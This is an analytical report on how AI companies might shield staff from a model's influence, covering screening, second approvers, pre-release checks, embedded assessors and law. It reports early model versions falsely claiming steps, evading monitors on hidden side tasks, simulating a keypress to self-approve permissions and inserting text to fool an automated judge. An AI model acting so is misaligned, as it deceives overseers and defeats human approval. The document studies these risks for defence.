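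AI companies mostly can't use polygraphs for this, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff or applicants, with a few exceptions that include some national security work. Criminal-record checks have limits as well. OpenAI states in its job adverts that it considers qualified applicants with arrest or conviction records, in line with Californian fair-chance laws.

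An unproven test could also cause problems under discrimination law. If it flagged women or members of one ethnic group much more often than others, an American employer would normally have to show that the test was related to the job and necessary for the business, which would be hard without validation. Employees' beliefs may be protected too. In 2020 a British employment tribunal accepted that ethical veganism was a protected philosophical belief, and an employee who sincerely believes that AI systems deserve moral consideration might make a similar case.

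European privacy law gives health data special protection, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when their employer asks for such data. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

Continuous screening would probably need more personal information than a single test. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* suggests monitoring staff for stress, money problems, dissatisfaction, unusual office hours and signs of substance abuse. Some of these could well be relevant to AI influence, but most people who are stressed, in debt or working unusual hours are not a threat. If the company also searched staff conversations with its models for signs of dependence, staff who wanted to talk about their health or marriage could switch to another company's chatbot, where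 their employer wouldn't see what they wrote.

Monitoring could also discourage people from seeking help. Suppose 100 employees become seriously distressed in a year and 60 of them would normally tell a manager or the company's counselling service. If fear of losing sensitive work cuts that number to 20, the company hears from 40 fewer distressed employees than it did before screening. Those 40 may then confide more in the model, which is what the company was worried about.

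The screening results would themselves be dangerous, because a model could use a list of the staff most susceptible to AI influence to choose its targets. Anthropic has already given a model access to internal messages and documents so that it could review a risk report, and a model with similar access might find the list. Martin and Mercer suggest that AI could improve vetting by analysing large datasets and spotting unusual behaviour. That might work for finding thieves, but if a company used its own model to look for susceptible staff, the model could target the people it identified.

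### Limiting what one person can do

The alternative to screening is to assume that some staff are susceptible and make sure that none of them can do much harm alone. For example, Anthropic has recommended that access to critical AI systems be temporary and approved by a colleague. This works the same way whether the person requesting access is a spy, has been misled by a model or is making a mistake.

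In a company with 10 susceptible people among 5,000 employees, requiring a second approver would reduce the risk far more than testing staff. Without either measure, about one employee in 500 would take a harmful step on a model's behalf. A test that finds eight of the ten cuts that risk fivefold, but it also removes 798 people who aren't susceptible from their work. If a susceptible employee instead needs approval from a second person chosen at random, the chance that the second person is also susceptible is 9 in 4,999, or about 1 in 555. This cuts the risk more than 500-fold, and the company doesn't have to identify who is susceptible.

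That comparison overstates the benefit of a second approver, who may be relying on the same model. If a tenth of each person's susceptibility comes from a shared cause, the reduction is only about tenfold. At 20%, the second approver and the test are about equal, and at 30% the reduction is between three and four times, which is worse than the test. A company whose staff all depend on one model therefore can't assume that a second signature is better than screening. The comparison also assumes a much better test than any that exists.

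Access limits suit discrete actions such as copying weights, but there may be no obvious moment to require a second approval when a researcher gradually loses interest in a worrying result. Senior staff can also grant exceptions. Limits slow ordinary work too, but everyone shares the delay, and hundreds of people aren't left wondering why they failed a screening test.

### The best case for light screening

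Screening makes most sense for a small number of people whose power can't easily be split among several people. As a precedent, the Department of Energy cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If the false-alarm rate were 16%, a cut of that size would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged from about 3,200 to between 320 and 400.

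Testing a smaller group doesn't make the test more accurate. If 50 people at the AI company can approve access to weights, and they are as susceptible as their colleagues, there is only about a 10% chance that the group includes any of the ten highly susceptible people. The test would still flag about eight of the 50, and usually all eight would be false alarms. But the company could talk to eight people properly, which it couldn't do with 806.

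The company could skip the test and talk to all 50 staff. Every few months, someone outside their line of management could ask about workload, conflicts of interest and whether they have made sensitive decisions on a model's advice without checking it elsewhere. These questions are about present working conditions, so they are easier to answer truthfully than questions about character, and they mostly avoid medical matters. An exhausted employee could hand over their approval rights for two weeks without losing pay or giving a diagnosis.

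Holding about 50 conversations a quarter would miss staff who had no idea that a model had influenced them, but it might identify an engineer who is going through a divorce and has been approving requests at two in the morning. It would depend on staff believing that stepping back won't harm their careers. If nobody ever steps back, the company would have reason to suspect that they don't believe it.

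## What norms and rules govern staff who use the models?

No law or published company rule seems to be meant mainly to protect staff from a model's influence. Several rules still help, because they delay a model's release to staff, bring a second person into a decision or let outsiders see the evidence. Companies and lawmakers wrote these rules mostly to prevent theft, sabotage and runaway research.

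| Measure | Status | Aimed at influence on staff? |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour alignment check before staff use a model as an agent | Anthropic practice since early 2026 | No |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic trial, announced November 2026 | No |
| Two people to authorise access to model weights | Anthropic practice | No |
| Outside assessors working inside the company | Voluntary, at Anthropic and OpenAI | No, though one is reviewing tests for manipulation |
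| Reports on internal use | Law in California and New York, voluntary code in the EU | No, though the EU Code covers manipulation of important decision-makers |
| Sensitive decisions without AI advice | Proposal | Yes |
| Second opinions from another company's model | Proposal | Partly |
| Training and reminders about AI persuasion | Proposal for staff, tested on the public | Yes |

### Checks before staff get a model

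Anthropic's staff used to get a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour window in which only a small testing group could use the first deployable version. For that day, the company kept the model out of internal tools that let it act on its own, such as Claude Code.

A team from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding work, checked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They also suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and assessed that version. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation before opening the model to wider use.

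The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have taken steps it hadn't. The false claims are relevant to influence because a researcher who believes the model ran a check may trust a result that nobody has checked.

The one-day testing window missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. It says the testing missed the worst behaviours because they were rare, automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well, and the one-day limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. A small testing group also can't produce the variety of situations that a whole company does. Anthropic still thinks the check was worthwhile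 and plans to repeat it.

The listed assessments were meant to stop a misaligned model from acting against the company inside its own systems. None measured whether the model could change an employee's mind. Anthropic's fuller assessment did look for attempts to manipulate users, but the company said that Mythos Preview's limited release "significantly mitigates" the risk of manipulation. The limited release reduces that risk for the public, but not for Anthropic's own staff, who were using the model heavily.

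A company could adapt the replay to test for influence. It could collect real requests for advice, such as whether a bad test result was probably noise, and give them to both the old and new models. Reviewers would then compare the evidence each model mentioned or left out. If the new model slanted one answer in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of getting at least one slanted answer. A model can write that many overnight, but a person reading one a minute would need 500 hours, so another model would have to do most of the sorting.

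### A two-week wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI that improves its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. In one trial, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

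As worded, the promise restricts the model's work but not its contact with people. During those two weeks, staff could still use the new model for safety research, product work or even drafting a release decision, so safety researchers could be among the first people exposed to it.

Two weeks of careful use could reveal crude manipulation, flattery, requests for secrecy or a habit of telling different people different things, but not what happens after months of growing trust. An engineer who has 5,000 conversations a year would have only about 200 in two weeks. A small group of early users also probably wouldn't include the company's most susceptible person. If nobody uses the model during those two weeks, the company would need separate tests to learn anything about its influence.

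A staggered start would be more informative. The company could give the model to a random half of its teams two weeks before the rest, then compare how often each half widened a model's permissions, dismissed an alert or dropped a test. Only a large effect would show up in two weeks. To reliably detect a rise in approvals from 40% to 45%, the company would need about 1,500 decisions from each half. A rise wouldn't prove manipulation, because staff may have good reason to give a better model more permissions.

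Critics have focused on how little the 14-day wait would slow AI research. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would come before AI reached a critical level of capability, so the waits would add only 84 days in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction but favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. For detecting a model's influence on staff, the length of the wait probably matters less than whether anyone uses the time to look for that influence.

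### Second approvers and separate roles

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to model weights. A company could apply the same rule to switching off a monitor, widening a model's permissions or discarding a safety test. Two approvers who consult the same model may make the same mistake, so the second should see the original evidence and write down a view before reading any summary by the model.

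The company also has to know that a person gave the approval. In one incident, an early version of Mythos Preview started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve the agent's requests for permission. In fewer than ten other cases, an early version inserted text meant to trick an automated judge into accepting an answer it kept rejecting. Anthropic thinks the trick was very unlikely to fool most models, and its monitoring found no such case with the final version.

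No human approver was deceived in these incidents, and the models seem to have acted only to finish their tasks. But a model can treat an approver as an obstacle without having a long-term plan. Requiring a physical security key would prevent a model from giving approval by simulating a keypress, but the model could still try to persuade the approver to use the key.

Human reviewers can also make poor decisions when no model has influenced them. Anthropic runs automated checks for faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks that models learn from. By spring 2026 staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic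 plans to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning. A power-seeking model would benefit from influencing these decisions, so the change should help against AI influence too.

The April overhaul also partly separated building environments from judging them. The people who had made them still tested and fixed them, but every fixed environment needed a new certification before it could be used in training again. Similarly, Anthropic shows an internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it removes from public risk reports and asks whether removing them was appropriate.

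The case for having different people build and evaluate a model is stronger when the concern is influence. Builders have a stake in the model's success and have often spent months talking to it, so evaluators with less stake and less exposure are more likely to notice a poor argument. Evaluators still have to use the model to test it, but a company could at least ask them not to use it to interpret their results or write their report.

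### Less restricted agents and recorded conversations

In August 2026 Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than its standard ones. These controls may not help if a model has persuaded someone that the safeguards are unnecessary, because that person would remove them on purpose. A company could require a written reason, a second approver and an expiry date for deliberate exceptions.

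An agent can also become less restricted gradually. Kwon and Casper note that internal users may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. Each change may look trivial to the person making it, so someone should occasionally review the changes together.

Records of internal use can reveal problems too rare for any one employee to notice. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses (0.0002%). An engineer who read 50,000 responses a year would see such a case less than once a decade on average. But the monitoring targeted behaviour such as false claims and attempts to get round restrictions, which is much easier to recognise than slanted advice.

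Staff will reasonably dislike having their employer read their conversations. A company could reduce the intrusion by examining the model's answers before the staff's questions. An automated check could look for cases where the model described the same test result differently, without knowing who had asked. A person would read a full conversation only after an alert, and that person shouldn't be the employee's manager. The company should also tell staff how long it keeps records and restrict its models' access to them.

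Personal conversations are harder to write rules for. If the company records them, staff may discuss their problems with another chatbot instead, but if it doesn't, it could miss a model gaining emotional influence over someone. One compromise is to offer a separate assistant for private matters, with no access to work systems and no record that the employer can read. The company would lose some evidence of emotional influence, but the assistant that knew about an engineer's divorce would be separate from the one requesting more permissions from her at work.

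### Decisions without AI advice, second opinions and training

The most direct way to keep a model from influencing a decision is to make the decision without its advice. A company could do this for a few choices, such as whether to release a model or how to interpret a borderline safety result. It would lose some good advice, because the model's suggestions are sometimes better than the staff's, as Anthropic found in its test of research judgement.

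Staff would keep most of the benefit of the model's advice if each person read it only after writing down a verdict and the main reason for it. They could then change the verdict. This would also produce a record of how often the model changed people's minds and in which direction. If it regularly changed their minds about its own permissions but seldom about anything else, someone should find out why.

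A committee that meets without AI may still rely on evidence that a model has selected, so its members would need to look at some of the original results themselves. People may also ignore the rule against using AI, just as many developers in METR's second trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. No AI company appears to have published a test of AI-free decisions, so the case for them is still theoretical.

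A second opinion from another company's model is easier to get. Models from different companies share many errors, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement helps people choose which answers to check. If a team put 400 sensitive questions a month to two models and the models disagreed on 5%, people would have 20 questions to examine. Secrecy is the main obstacle, because a company won't want to send a competitor details of its unreleased model. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, though that model would probably be less capable.

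Awareness training has better evidence. Fan and colleagues tested a tutorial, and Orchinik and Rand tested a warning. Both helped members of the public resist persuasion, but nobody seems to have tried either on AI company staff.

The timing of a warning seems to matter. In the phishing study by Lain and colleagues, warnings on suspicious emails helped, but training pages for employees who had just fallen for a simulated email didn't make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them more susceptible. A question on an approval form, such as "Has anyone checked this without the model?", may therefore work better than an annual course. People would probably stop noticing the question eventually, so the company should change it occasionally and run drills to see whether it still works.

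Distressed staff, including anyone who feels that only the model understands them, should be able to see a human counsellor who has no say over their security clearance or promotion. There seems to be no published evidence that such support makes people harder for a model to sway, but it is worth offering anyway, because most distressed employees will have problems unrelated to AI influence.

### Outside assessors

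Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first trial, in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such assessors ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-level access too.

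Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members get company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

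Those removals can be substantial. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate.

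OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo's access has set limits, but Apollo may explain those limits publicly.

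Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most relevant to AI influence. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). If the evaluations test only for manipulation of customers, Transluce would be in a good position to point out that they leave out OpenAI's own staff.

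NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, although he welcomes the choice of assessors. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that may be true but points out that Altman's personal promise went further.

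Assessors who use a company's model to analyse its records can also pick up the same slant as the staff. Anthropic gave METR free use of AI for its autumn study, and METR used most of it for data analysis. In an earlier investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

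Assessors have some protection. They arrive looking for faults, they can consult colleagues elsewhere, and Anthropic's criteria bar them from owning shares in the company they assess. They could also read a random sample of the records themselves, or use another developer's model. Security rules may prevent them from sending confidential data to that developer, so the company being assessed could let them run an independent model on its own computers.

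Gyges (2026) disputes these assessors' independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check and citing its own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Such ties could also expose assessors to a model's influence indirectly, because a company researcher who repeats the model's reassuring explanation over lunch may sound like an independent source.

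Funding could also be a problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund assessors and that there are no standards yet for their access or reporting.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to raise serious concerns with the board. Assessors would cover at least the monitoring of agents, their security controls and the alignment of models. Assessors who can interview employees and read internal messages could also study influence on staff, which isn't on that list. They might pick 20 recent decisions about a model's permissions and ask everyone involved what advice they had received and from where.

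### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, have almost identical rules on internal use. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They must also review their safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and must normally send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies must follow their own plans, but that neither law sets a minimum standard for what a plan contains.

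Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice report how they have used a model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. These reports could show that a company relies on a model to evaluate the model's successor.

Kwon and Casper find several gaps in the rules. Neither state law defines "extensively", so it is unclear when ordinary testing becomes regulated use. Companies decide for themselves which changes to a model are big enough to report, although an internal model may change every day. Regulators get summaries rather than the underlying test results, and can't independently verify those summaries. Under the EU Code, detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market, so there is some doubt about whether they are required for models used only inside the company.

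A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would do less about internal use. It would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first need to know which companies to ask. Its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only to systems released outside the company. An Illinois law goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

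Whistleblower protection is uneven. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. Under the EU Code, informing workers about whistleblower policies and not retaliating against them are signs of a healthy safety culture.

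SB 53's whistleblower protections might not cover an infrastructure engineer or a contractor who rates answers, even if they notice a model giving odd advice. A whistleblower also has to recognise that something is wrong, so a colleague of the person the model misled would probably have to make the report.

None of the three frameworks specifically mentions a model influencing its developer's staff. A model that persuades an evaluator to drop a test has arguably evaded oversight as the state laws mean it, but a company could easily read those laws as referring to hacking and disabled monitors. The EU Code comes closer because the risks it lists include harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, and an executive who approves releases would seem to be one of those people.

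More detailed disclosure would help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies report roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are, what rules they follow and how the models score on tests that include persuasion. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. But none of these items is among the paper's four priority disclosures. The most relevant of those is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

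Having to disclose problems could discourage companies from looking for them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues would deal with this by publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. For influence on staff, a regulator could start by asking how many employees had reported a model trying to sway them and, if none had, whether the company had given them any way to report it.

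### Cost, delay and suspicion

Requiring a second person's approval is practical if a company saves it for important decisions. Suppose that 1,000 well-placed staff each make one sensitive decision a day, and a second person spends ten minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take about 167 hours a day, or the work of 21 full-time employees. If the rule covered ten decisions per person a day, it would take more than 200 employees, and many reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them.

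Companies can make a large effort when they think it is necessary. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The best argument for putting some of these rules into law is that this effort was voluntary. Anthropic could choose differently next time, and a competitor that skips such precautions can move faster.

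Delaying staff access to a new model can also reduce safety. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, so while staff waited for it, they were using a model that seemed less trustworthy. Long waits make the most sense when a new model is much more capable and nobody yet knows how it behaves.

Extra checks might also make colleagues suspicious of each other, especially if asking for a second opinion sounds like an accusation. It would help to apply the same rule to everyone, including the chief executive, and to ask staff to report what the model did rather than what they think of a colleague. An engineer will find it easier to write "the model asked me not to tell my team" than "my manager trusts the model too much". The security team can also search other conversations for the same request.
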